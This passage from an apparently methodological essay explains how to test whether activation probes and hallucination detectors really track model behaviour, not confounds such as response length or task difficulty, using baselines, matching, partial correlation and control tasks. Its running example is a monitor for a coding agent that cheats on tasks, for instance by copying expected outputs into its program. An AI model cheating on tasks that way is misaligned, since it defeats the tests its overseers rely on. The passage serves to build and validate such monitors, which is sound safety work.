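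Much of this may come from the type of request. For the five models that write text, 97% to 99% of diagnoses contained a hallucination, compared with 21% to 65% of answers to yes-or-no questions. Diagnoses averaged 1,876 characters and yes-or-no answers averaged 299, so the length of a response indicates which type of request it answers.

Within each type, the AUROC of length was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for general descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. Even the 0.789 may partly reflect which model was responding, because the sixth model, which picks findings from a list, had both the shortest diagnoses and the lowest hallucination rate.

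Length doesn't explain every detector's success. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 measures of uncertainty with a token count. When Llama-2-13B summarised documents or answered questions about them, the token count was the best predictor of hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.75. Among responses of similar length, the token count's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, as expected if each group spans a narrow enough range of lengths.

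Two measures based on token probabilities behaved differently. For Mistral-7B, they scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every length group, so they were measuring something besides length. For both Llama models, they scored near or below chance. A team therefore has to check length separately for each model and detector.

A fair comparison gives the baseline only the length available when the probe makes its prediction. If the team reads its feature after five turns, the baseline should use the length of those five turns. If it reads the feature after a fixed number of tokens, every response has the same length at that point, so a length baseline can't predict anything.

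### The model's confidence

Token confidence is usually the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The lowest log-probability in the response is also useful, since one uncertain name or number can matter more than many confident ordinary words. *The Illusion of Progress* reports AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.79 for average log-probability, across two models and three sets of questions, with a language model as judge. This average is easy to beat on some datasets, so beating it doesn't show much.

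In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues compare a direction in the model's activations mainly with token confidence. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers on fifty questions, and used the resulting direction to score new answers. On science questions, the direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's choices from 28.7% to 80.4%.

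But the direction was fitted to fifty labelled questions from the same benchmark, while token confidence used no labels. The direction may partly encode what right answers on that benchmark look like. A word-count classifier fitted to the same fifty questions would have tested this.

Two other results from Armstrong and colleagues make the concern more serious. In three small models, a direction fitted to science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 38 to 45 for one fitted to TruthfulQA. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, using the science direction to choose among them lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%. They attribute that failure to the different format of the answers.

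Comparing a correctness probe with the model's stated confidence tests another rival explanation, that the probe only tracks the model's own judgement. Lu found that a correctness direction can track that judgement, so a probe should have to improve on it. The simplest way to measure stated confidence is to ask the model for a percentage, but the percentages often vary too little to rank responses. In Wang and Li's test, Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained hallucinations.

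Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "yes". In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, this probability had an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama-2-13B on the document tasks and was uninformative for the other two models. The team should include both kinds of confidence in the baseline, since either could be uninformative for its agent.

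### Readers of the same text

The simplest text baseline counts words and short sequences of letters, gives less weight to those that occur in most texts, and fits a linear classifier to these weighted counts. A stronger baseline fine-tunes a language model to predict the label from the text. Both should use the same labelled examples as the probe, and their input should include the prompt and response only up to the point where the probe reads the activations.

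In principle, a good enough reader could always match the probe, because the model computes its activations from the text, and anyone with the text and the model's weights could do the same. If a probe does better than a reader, the text still contains the information, but the activations make it easier to extract. The size of the probe's advantage also depends on how good the reader is, so the team should try more than one reader.

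For the coding team, the natural comparison is a language model that reads the agent's transcript up to the same turn as the probe. If this reader predicts as well as the probe, the probe may still be the better monitor because it takes less compute to run. But the team can't use the probe's AUROC as evidence that the probe found something hidden inside the model.

### A worked case

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, applies most of these baselines to one probe and corrects errors in earlier versions. The paper tests whether activations early in a model's reasoning predict whether its answer will be right, using Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the tests used logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Proof depth, the number of rules needed for the proof, sets the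 difficulty.

**Answers stated before the cut.** Kirin originally cut each response at the line announcing the final answer and gave the probe the activations from everything before it. On 680 puzzles, adding the activations to a baseline that used length and token confidence raised its AUROC by 0.111. But models often state a conclusion while reasoning and then repeat it on the answer line. In an audit of 510 of the puzzles, 56% of the usable responses stated the correct conclusion before the cut. The improvement could therefore have come from information about an answer the model had already given, rather than from predicting whether a later answer would be correct.

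Kirin also tested the probe on school arithmetic problems, with a limit of 224 tokens per response. Only 60.6% of the responses counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, the model was right in 94.2% of the responses that gave a usable answer. Many of the original "errors" were responses that ran out of space, so a probe could score well by predicting which responses would be long. On this task, Kirin also cut off the text given to the probe at the first appearance of the correct number if that came before the answer line, so the amount of text depended on the label the probe had to predict.

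Kirin then designed a new test and fixed the main choices before generating the data. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of each response, and Kirin excluded any response that contained an answer within those tokens. Kirin chose 48 without looking at the labels, because it was the longest cutoff at which at least three quarters of the responses used for fitting did not yet contain an answer. On 412 new responses, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and token confidence had an AUROC of 0.515, a difference of 0.243 (interval 0.129 to 0.365).

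Kirin combined the activations with the baseline features by putting them all into one table and compressing it to the few directions along which the data varied most. The table had 24,576 columns of activations and only a handful of baseline features, so the baseline features almost disappeared, keeping 0.011% of the weight in an early sample. The "combined" predictor was effectively the probe alone, and its gain over the baseline was just the difference between the probe's AUROC and the baseline's.

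Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and adding the other features afterwards. The error can make a gain look too large or too small. In Kirin's next experiment, the probe and the full baseline had nearly equal AUROCs, so the old method would have given a gain of about 0.002 instead of the correct 0.053.

Token confidence is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. When Kirin checked the new data, proof depth and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.686. Adding both to the baseline reduced the gain to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162. Because this check came after the main result, Kirin tested difficulty again on 1,164 new puzzles, all with a proof depth of 3 or 4.

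The new baseline combined token confidence with six question features, including the proof depth, the number of rules and which option was correct. The correct option wouldn't be available for a new question, but the activations contained it, so leaving it out of the baseline would have favoured the probe.

| Predictor | First set, AUROC | Second set, AUROC | Second set, same-question pairs ranked correctly |
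|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | |
| Token confidence and question features | | 0.681 | 52% |
| Word counts | 0.641 | | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 62% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 72% |
| Probe on activations | 0.758 | 0.683 | 74% |
| Probe and full baseline | | 0.734 | 69% |

On the second set, the activations added 0.153 to token confidence alone but only 0.053 to the full baseline. The change in method accounts for an unknown part of that difference. The interval for the smaller gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the result is compatible with either no gain or a useful one. The result also depended on how the software divided the questions when fitting the probe, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions.

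The test had 326 held-out questions. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 on either side of the estimate would take about eight times as many, or roughly 2,700. Kirin also warns that the drop in the gain doesn't measure how much of the information in the activations is about difficulty.

The comparison between right and wrong answers to the same question is clearer. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), which difficulty can't explain. A test using the activations at the end of the prompt also supports this. When Kirin added those activations to the baseline, the first 48 tokens still contributed a gain of 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089), although this interval also included zero under some divisions of the questions.

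However, the best text reader, a small model called DeBERTa that is often used to classify text, had nearly the same AUROC as the probe on both sets and ranked about as many same-question pairs correctly. The fine-tuned Qwen model did worse, so a team that tried only Qwen would have concluded that the activations contained much more than the text. Even DeBERTa was unreliable. When Kirin relabelled the first set by each response's first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose to 0.777.

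Both the probe and the readers seem to have detected something related to how soon the model commits to an answer. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer came earlier in its response than the right answer did in its own, and 52% of the remaining pairs, which is close to chance. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. If so, the probe would be tracking haste, and would fail on tasks where quick answers tend to be right.

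Tests of this result in two other settings were inconclusive. On 2,000 arithmetic problems, the probe ranked 53% of same-question pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On the puzzles with a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance (50%) as well as effects large enough to matter.

Kirin also tested whether the activations help with decisions about finished answers. In one test, a probe on complete responses chose one of four answers to each of 39 puzzles. It chose a correct answer 34 times, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. A selector that used only length, formatting and whether the response had hit the token limit chose a correct answer 35 times. Most groups included a response with no usable answer, and in 26 groups, avoiding that response guaranteed a correct choice.

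Another test used a baseline that decided which answers to accept partly by counting how many of the model's other answers agreed. The probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable to this baseline. Its remaining advantage was that it could give a score before the model had finished any of the answers.

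## Matching and statistical adjustment

If the coding team has only one attempt at each task, it can still compare attempts at tasks of similar difficulty, or use difficulty to predict the feature's score and subtract the prediction. Both methods control only for what the team has measured, and inaccurate measurements make that control incomplete.

### The precedent in brain imaging

Brain researchers encountered this problem first. They train classifiers, called decoders, on activity patterns from functional MRI (fMRI) scans, much as others train probes on a model's activations. In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) tested whether prefrontal cortex activity shows which of two rules a person is following. A decoder seemed to tell the rules apart, but the result disappeared when the researchers controlled for reaction time, which tends to rise with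 difficulty.

Some people were slower with one rule and some with the other. In a conventional analysis, these differences cancel out across the group because a rise in activity in one person offsets a fall in another. They don't cancel in decoding accuracy, which measures how well the rules can be told apart, regardless of which one produces more activity. If slower responses let a decoder reach 60% accuracy in every participant, the group average is 60%, whichever rule each person found harder.

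Pooled data can also hide the confound when a team fits a separate probe for each programming language and averages the AUROCs. Cheating might be more common on hard tasks in Python and on easy tasks in Rust, so that difficulty and cheating look unrelated when the languages are combined. Each probe could still score well by detecting difficulty. The team therefore has to check for the confound within each set of examples that gets its own probe.

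*BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* (2009) cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies, only 9% of which had modelled reaction time. But reaction time doesn't always confound the results. In *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* (2014), a reply to Todd and colleagues, Woolgar, Golland and Bode removed reaction time in two ways and found that its effect on rule decoding in their own data was negligible. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) used a simpler check. A decoder distinguished thinking about oneself from thinking about someone else with 63.1% accuracy, while the same method distinguished slow blocks of trials from fast ones with only 51.7% accuracy, which is no better than chance. Reaction time is therefore unlikely to explain the first result.

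According to Discover's *fMRI more voxels more problems*, Todd and colleagues objected only to claims that a brain region *represents* information, not to claims that its activity predicts behaviour.

### Matched pairs

The most direct approach is to find pairs of attempts that are alike except for the cheating:

1. Before looking at the feature's scores, the team decides how close a match must be, such as within 0.1 in pass rate and 10% in transcript length.
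2. It pairs each cheating attempt with an honest attempt at another task that falls within those limits, and drops any attempt without a partner.
3. It counts the share of pairs in which the cheating attempt has the higher score, with ties counting as half, as in AUROC.
4. It checks that pass rate and length no longer predict which attempt in a pair involves cheating.

*Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* (2013) used matching to find out why part of the frontal cortex is more active when a task contains conflicting information. The difference in activity disappeared among trials matched on reaction time. Because matching discards data, which can make a small effect undetectable, the study also compared the matched trials with an unmatched subsample. The difference was significantly smaller in the matched trials. The coding team can run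 the same check by drawing unmatched samples of the same size as the matched ones.

The attempts that can be matched may not be typical. If the agent cheats on nearly all of the hardest tasks, there will be few honest attempts at those tasks to pair with the cheating ones, and the result will mostly apply to easier tasks.

Matching can also make a classifier look better than it is. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, so the researchers dropped participants until brain size and gender were nearly uncorrelated. This removed 46% of the participants for one type of scan and 40% for the other. They expected the classifier to perform worse after matching, but it often performed better.

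To find out why dropping examples raised accuracy, Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and examined the one with the largest gain, from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier was wrong on 75% of the dropped examples but only 20% of the kept ones, so the procedure had mostly removed hard cases. They chose this dataset because it was extreme, but they found the same tendency in the real scans.

For the coding team, this could happen if the feature's score is slightly lower on hard tasks. Cheating is more common on those tasks, so the team would balance the sample by dropping many cheating attempts at the hardest ones, the attempts the feature is most likely to miss. The team should also score the dropped attempts and report how many there were and how well the feature did on them.

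### Strata

Stratifying keeps more of the data. The team groups its attempts into strata by difficulty or length and computes the AUROC in each. It can combine these into a single figure in the same way as the within-problem AUROC, using strata of similar tasks in place of single tasks.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, used strata to test a detector for agents that invent details. If a user asks for a flight without giving a date, for example, the agent may make one up. The detector is a small set of extra weights that processes the text alongside the agent's own model and flags such calls. They sorted 303 calls by length into four equal groups and compared the detector with a language model trained to judge the same calls from the text:

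| Length in characters | Share hallucinated | Detector AUROC | Text judge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

Length is too weak a predictor to explain the detector's success. A score based only on a call's length group would have an AUROC of about 0.59 on these data. The detector also did well when Vijayvargiya and Lokesh grouped the calls by two proxies for difficulty. Its AUROC ranged from 0.926 to 0.978 across groups with different numbers of required details, and from 0.959 to 0.982 across groups with different conversation lengths.

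The top group in this test covers almost a fivefold range of lengths, so length could still help to rank calls within it. Within the longest tenth of calls, the detector's AUROC was 0.865, but that group had only 31 calls and the standard error was 0.08. They also varied length and difficulty one at a time. Holding both equal would have needed far more data, because four length groups and three difficulty groups would split the existing calls into twelve strata of about 25 each.

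### Partial correlation

Partial correlation uses all the data and doesn't require any grouping. The team predicts the feature's score from difficulty with a linear regression, does the same for cheating (coded as 0 or 1), and correlates what the two regressions leave unexplained. With F for the feature, Y for the outcome and D for difficulty, the result is

r(F,Y | D) = [r(F,Y) − r(F,D) × r(Y,D)] / √{[1 − r(F,D)²] × [1 − r(Y,D)²]}

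If difficulty is the only link between the feature and the outcome, r(F,Y) equals the product in the numerator, so the result is zero.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, applied statistical adjustment to a measure of confidence based on how far a model concentrates its probabilities on one option for the first token of its answer. Across three models and two sets of trivia questions, the measure predicted correct answers with AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.895, but it was also lower for longer answers, with correlations of −0.11 to −0.25. After Gabriel and Wang removed the effect of correctness from both confidence and length, the correlations shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 on one set of questions and between −0.05 and −0.18 on the other.

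Among answers that are equally correct, confidence depends only a little on length. A sceptic would instead ask whether confidence still predicts correctness among answers of equal length. To answer that, Gabriel and Wang would have had to remove the effect of length from both confidence and correctness.

Their raw correlations nearly rule out length as the only link between confidence and correctness. If it were, the correlation between confidence and correctness would be the product of length's correlations with each. One of those is at most 0.25 in size, so the product couldn't exceed 0.25. Even the lowest AUROC, 0.727, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 if confidence is roughly normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones.

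### Adjusting a measurement for length

A team can also remove a confounder's effect from the feature alone, which researchers call residualising. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, a study of how a model's activations change as it reasons. They treated the activations as a path through space and measured its directness, the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. A longer path tends to be less direct for purely mechanical reasons.

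For each problem, they averaged directness and length over five runs. For each model and layer, they then fitted

directness = β₀ + β₁ × log(length) + residual

and calculated the rank correlation between the residual and the problem's difficulty. On competitive programming problems, six models trained to reason had a median correlation of −0.73 before the adjustment and +0.41 after it. Harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths, but once length was accounted for they produced more direct ones. For ordinary models the median after adjustment was −0.04. The contrast was much weaker in maths (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent in logic problems (+0.26 against +0.24).

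Gjølbye and colleagues adjusted directness for length but did not adjust difficulty for it. With ordinary correlations, the result has the same sign as the partial correlation but is closer to zero, so this method is more cautious.

The shape of the regression is a bigger worry. Replacing log(length) with one over the square root of length gave adjusted correlations that agreed closely with the original ones (rank correlation 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length eliminated the agreement (−0.003), and grouping runs by length made it negative (−0.62). The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems persisted under all four methods, though its size varied. A second measure, of how unevenly the path bends, agreed better across methods, but its median for the reasoning models still ranged from −0.50 to −0.02. A team that adjusts for length should try several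 shapes and check that the residuals no longer vary with length.

Adjusting for response length isn't a substitute for adjusting for difficulty. In *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark in which models match maps to street photographs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on harder problems, while two fine-tuned versions of a smaller Qwen model wrote about the same amount on all of them. For those two models, length would be almost useless as a measure of difficulty.

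### Removing difficulty from the activations

The previous methods test a feature that the team already has. To find out whether a probe could detect cheating without using difficulty, the team can remove difficulty from the activations before fitting one:

1. Divide the tasks into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Using only the fitting set, predict each activation from difficulty with a linear regression. For activation j, this gives an intercept aⱼ and a slope bⱼ.
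3. Replace each activation hⱼ with hⱼ − aⱼ − bⱼ × difficulty in both sets, keeping the values of aⱼ and bⱼ from the fitting set.
4. Fit the probe on the adjusted fitting set and compute its AUROC on the adjusted test set.

Huang and colleagues similarly removed surface properties from activations on planning questions. *Family lexicon* (2024) used these steps to remove the length of people's names from recordings of brain activity.

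Running the regression once on all the data lets the test examples influence the adjustment. This can make results look too bad, although leakage from test data usually makes them look too good. When Snoek and colleagues removed the effect of brain size using all their participants at once, the classifier often did significantly worse than chance. In simulated data with no real signal, 1,000 measurements per example and a confounder that matched the label perfectly, its accuracy was 0%. When they fitted the regression on the fitting set alone, accuracy in the simulations stayed at chance, as it should, and accuracy on the real scans fell but remained above chance.

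The 0% results from regressing the confounder out of the whole dataset. If the confounder matches the label perfectly, this leaves every measurement uncorrelated with the label across the full dataset, so any positive correlation in the fitting set must be offset by a negative one in the test set. A classifier that learns the correlation in the fitting set therefore predicts the wrong labels in the test set. Probes are especially prone to this problem because they use thousands of activations.

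*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (2020) compared the two versions on another brain-scan task and found that the one fitted without test data gave better estimates of performance on new people. When the new dataset differed from the original, the four correction methods tested gave mixed results. An adjustment that works on the team's own tasks may therefore fail on a customer's tasks.

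A linear regression also removes only linear traces of difficulty. An activation that is high on very easy and very hard tasks but low on those in between may have no linear relation to difficulty. The adjustment would then leave it unchanged, and a nonlinear probe could still use it. The team can check for this by trying to predict difficulty from the adjusted activations with the same kind of probe. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (2022) reports checks of this kind after each of three corrections for sex and recruitment site.

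### When difficulty is measured with error

All these methods leave part of the confound in place if the difficulty measure is noisy. Suppose a feature correlates at 0.8 with a task's true difficulty, cheating correlates at 0.7 with it, and nothing else connects the feature to cheating. The feature and cheating then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The team doesn't know the true difficulty. It has a pass rate from four attempts, with a reliability of 2/3 if true pass rates are evenly spread. The measured difficulty M has a correlation of √(2/3) = 0.816 with the true difficulty. If the noise is unrelated to the feature and to cheating, their correlations with M shrink by that factor:

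r(F,M) = 0.8 × 0.816 = 0.653

r(Y,M) = 0.7 × 0.816 = 0.572

Putting these into the formula for partial correlation gives

r(F,Y | M) = (0.56 − 0.653 × 0.572) / √[(1 − 0.427) × (1 − 0.327)] = 0.187 / 0.621 = 0.30

The team has adjusted for difficulty and still finds a correlation of 0.30, although the feature has no link to cheating except through difficulty. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47, so the result would look statistically secure. Adding tasks would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Adding attempts per task does help:

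| Attempts used to measure difficulty | Reliability | Correlation left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

A precise measure of the wrong kind of difficulty is just as bad. In *RIDE*, human difficulty ratings correlated with model performance at about 0.52 in absolute value. If they correlated that strongly with the true difficulty for the team's agent, they would act like a measure with a reliability of 0.52², or 0.27, and adjusting for them would leave a correlation of 0.48 between the feature and the outcome.

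Matching and stratifying on a noisy pass rate have the same flaw. A hard task may look average because the agent got lucky. So if cheating attempts come mostly from hard tasks, they will tend to be on harder tasks than the honest attempts they are matched with.

Stratification adds its own error because tasks within a stratum still differ in difficulty. If true difficulty is normally distributed and the team measures it perfectly, but divides the tasks only into an easy half and a hard half, the average correlation within the halves is still about 0.32. Using five equal strata reduces it to 0.12.

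For the same reason, activations that encode only the true difficulty will show a gain over a baseline that contains a noisy pass rate.

If the team knows the reliability, it can correct for the noise by dividing r(F,M) and r(Y,M) by the square root of the reliability before using the formula. In the example, this restores the correlations to 0.8 and 0.7 and brings the partial correlation to zero. But the correction depends on a good estimate of the reliability. If the team believed it was 0.8 when it was really 2/3, the partial correlation would still be 0.18.

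### Adjusting away a real signal

The opposite mistake is to adjust for something that the bad behaviour causes. An agent that cheats may write a longer transcript because it has to find the expected outputs, copy them into the program and explain the result. Suppose a feature that really tracks cheating has a correlation of 0.6 with it, cheating has a correlation of 0.7 with transcript length, and the feature is related to length only through cheating. Adjusting for length lowers the feature's correlation with cheating to 0.47, even though length is not a confounder.

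Adjusting for length can also create a correlation where there was none. Suppose difficulty and cheating are unrelated across a set of tasks, but each lengthens the transcript and has a correlation of 0.6 with its length. A feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with difficulty, and is otherwise unrelated to cheating, has no correlation with cheating before adjustment and a correlation of −0.41 after it. This happens because, among transcripts of equal length, those without cheating tend to come from harder tasks, since something other than cheating must account for their length. Keeping only the attempts that pass the tests causes the same problem.

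The team can avoid both errors by measuring the length and the feature before the first suspicious action.

Adjusting for difficulty can also remove a real signal if difficulty causes cheating through the feature, as it may with Anthropic's "desperate" vector. Suppose the feature correlates with cheating at 0.7 because it causes cheating, and difficulty affects cheating only through the feature. If the feature's correlation with difficulty is 0.8, a perfect adjustment lowers its correlation with cheating from 0.70 to 0.51. If its correlation with difficulty is 0.95, the adjustment lowers its correlation with cheating to 0.29.

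A feature that had no effect on cheating had almost exactly the same correlation after adjustment for the noisy measure of difficulty. So an adjusted correlation of about 0.3 could come from a feature that causes the cheating or from one that only tracks difficulty, and the team can't tell which by adjusting further.

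## Control tasks and what they rule out

In a control task, unlike in statistical adjustment, the team replaces the real labels with artificial ones and fits the same kind of probe to the same activations. If the probe does well on labels that have nothing to do with cheating, its score on the real labels is weaker evidence that it detects cheating. The way the team makes the artificial labels determines what the control can rule out. The best-known version tests for memorising, but it can't show whether the probe is detecting difficulty.

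### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks and applied them to part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, tagged words with about 97% accuracy. But a probe with enough capacity could have learned the tag of each word separately, without using any grammatical information in the activations.

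To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, every "cat" in the data counted as an adverb. No grammatical rule predicts such tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
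|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, and it could memorise almost any tags it was given. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the activations encode grammar. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to tell which word the model is reading.

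### Why a difficulty probe passes

A probe can learn the random tags only because the same words appear in the fitting and test data. Many later papers instead shuffle the labels across all examples and test on new ones. Memorising shuffled labels doesn't help on new examples, so the probe's AUROC should be about 0.5. A much higher score would point to a fault, such as copies of test examples in the fitting data. A score near 0.5 shows that the probe's success depends on the real labels, but that success may still come from difficulty. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with difficulty as well as with cheating, so a probe that detects only difficulty would also score about 0.5.

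A probe can pass a shuffled-label test even if it detects only a confounder. Zare (2026) shows this in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, where the known confounder is the dataset a recording came from. Zare fitted probes to predict the source dataset from five networks trained on EEG recordings of brain activity. The probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for every network, and shuffling the labels reduced their average AUROC to between 0.488 and 0.506.

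*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from the same test. Its probes predicted correct medical answers with AUROCs of 0.710 to 0.770, against an average of 0.488 with shuffled labels, and it concludes that they detect correctness rather than spurious structure. Probes that only detected hard questions could have produced the same figures. The 0.488 is also an average over layers, while shuffled labels gave up to 0.622 at the best layer. That is the fairer comparison, because the paper reports its own probes' results at their best layer. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) is more careful. Shuffling the labels reduced its probes' accuracy on a three-way task to 0.332, from a range of 0.69 to 0.91, and it concludes only that the probes depend on meaningful labels.

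Testing on new questions has the same limitation. When Jia and Mu kept all continuations of a question on the same side of the split, their probes' accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. This rules out memorised questions as the explanation. It does not confirm, as they concluded, that the probes detect behaviour rather than artefacts of the question, because a probe can detect difficulty in questions it was not trained on.

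Shuffled labels are more informative when the value expected by chance is unknown. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured how much a correctness probe's score rose during a conversation in which the model kept giving wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose by 0.383 with real labels and by almost nothing with shuffled ones. For three other models, in at least one condition, between 29% and 59% of the shuffled-label probes matched the real probe's rise. In those models, the probes could still predict which first answers were correct, but the rise was not evidence about correctness.

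### Controls that keep difficulty in place

The coding team can adapt Hewitt and Liang's design by assigning one random label to all attempts at the same problem. If the team then splits each problem's attempts between the fitting and test data, the control measures how well the probe can memorise problems.

To test whether the probe relies on difficulty, the team should shuffle the real labels among attempts at the same problem. If the agent cheated on eight of ten attempts, a random eight of the ten are labeled "cheated" after the shuffle. Each problem keeps its cheating rate, so difficulty predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. The team then refits the probe and sees how much its AUROC drops. The team can also use difficulty as the label, to see how well the activations predict it.

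Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the agent cheats on 20% of attempts at each easy problem and 80% of attempts at each hard one. The table gives the expected AUROC of three idealised probes, refitted for each set of labels. The first can only recognise problems from its training data, the second detects only whether a problem is hard, and the third detects only cheating and makes no errors.

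| Labels | Test problems | Memorising probe | Difficulty probe | Cheating probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | New | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Real | Seen in fitting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled across all attempts | New | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One random label per problem | Seen in fitting | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real, shuffled within each problem | New | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Hard or easy | New | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

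Only the within-problem shuffle gives the difficulty probe a selectivity of zero (0.80 − 0.80). The cheating probe's selectivity is 0.32. The cheating probe scores above chance on the shuffled labels because cheating is more common on hard problems. Of the attempts with real cheating, 80% are on hard problems and 20% on easy ones, so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them are still labeled "cheated" after the shuffle.

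Real activations probably contain both signals. A probe that could use both perfectly would score 1.00 on the real labels and 0.80 on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be only 0.20. The better difficulty predicts cheating, the lower the maximum selectivity, so the team should report both AUROCs and their difference. The within-problem AUROC avoids this ceiling.

If the team has only one attempt per problem, it can shuffle labels among problems of similar difficulty. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image-generating models, similarly shuffled its probe's targets within each level of confidence. Wide difficulty bands weaken this control, as they weaken stratification. With a single band, the control becomes an ordinary shuffle, and the difficulty probe in the example gets a selectivity of 0.30, almost as high as the cheating probe's 0.32.

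The shuffled result also measures chance, so its value doesn't have to be assumed. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, shuffled each model's right and wrong answers within five bands of human difficulty. Its index of agreement was negative for every shuffled model, so an index of zero, which could be mistaken for chance, was better than chance.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* shuffled labels within each problem 200 times but kept the scores from probes fitted to the real labels. This tests whether those scores rank attempts better than chance, but not how well the whole fitting procedure can do on meaningless labels. To test that, the team should refit the probe after each shuffle. The paper acknowledges this limitation and makes no claim of statistical significance.

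### A control for position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used two controls of this kind for another confounder, position in the text. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions from 25 tasks and saved the activations at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each saved state into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

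Linear probes predicted these labels well on new questions. However, states early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The origin control assigns one random label to all states at the same position, so a probe can predict the label only by detecting the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate.

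| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can partly detect position, but predicting success from the success rate at each position gives an AUROC only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance. Selectivity on the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes, so position explains little of their performance.

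Question difficulty could still explain much of the probe's selectivity. At each position, the shuffle mixes labels across easy and hard questions, so it also breaks the link between labels and difficulty. A probe that detected only which questions the model finds easy would therefore keep its full selectivity. Mehrafarin and Konstas found no significant correlation between a probe's AUROC and the model's accuracy on its task, but this compares difficulty between tasks, not between questions within a task. Shuffling the labels within each question would settle whether difficulty explains the selectivity. Their data would allow this, since 96% of the questions for Llama and 97% for Qwen had both recovering and failed states.

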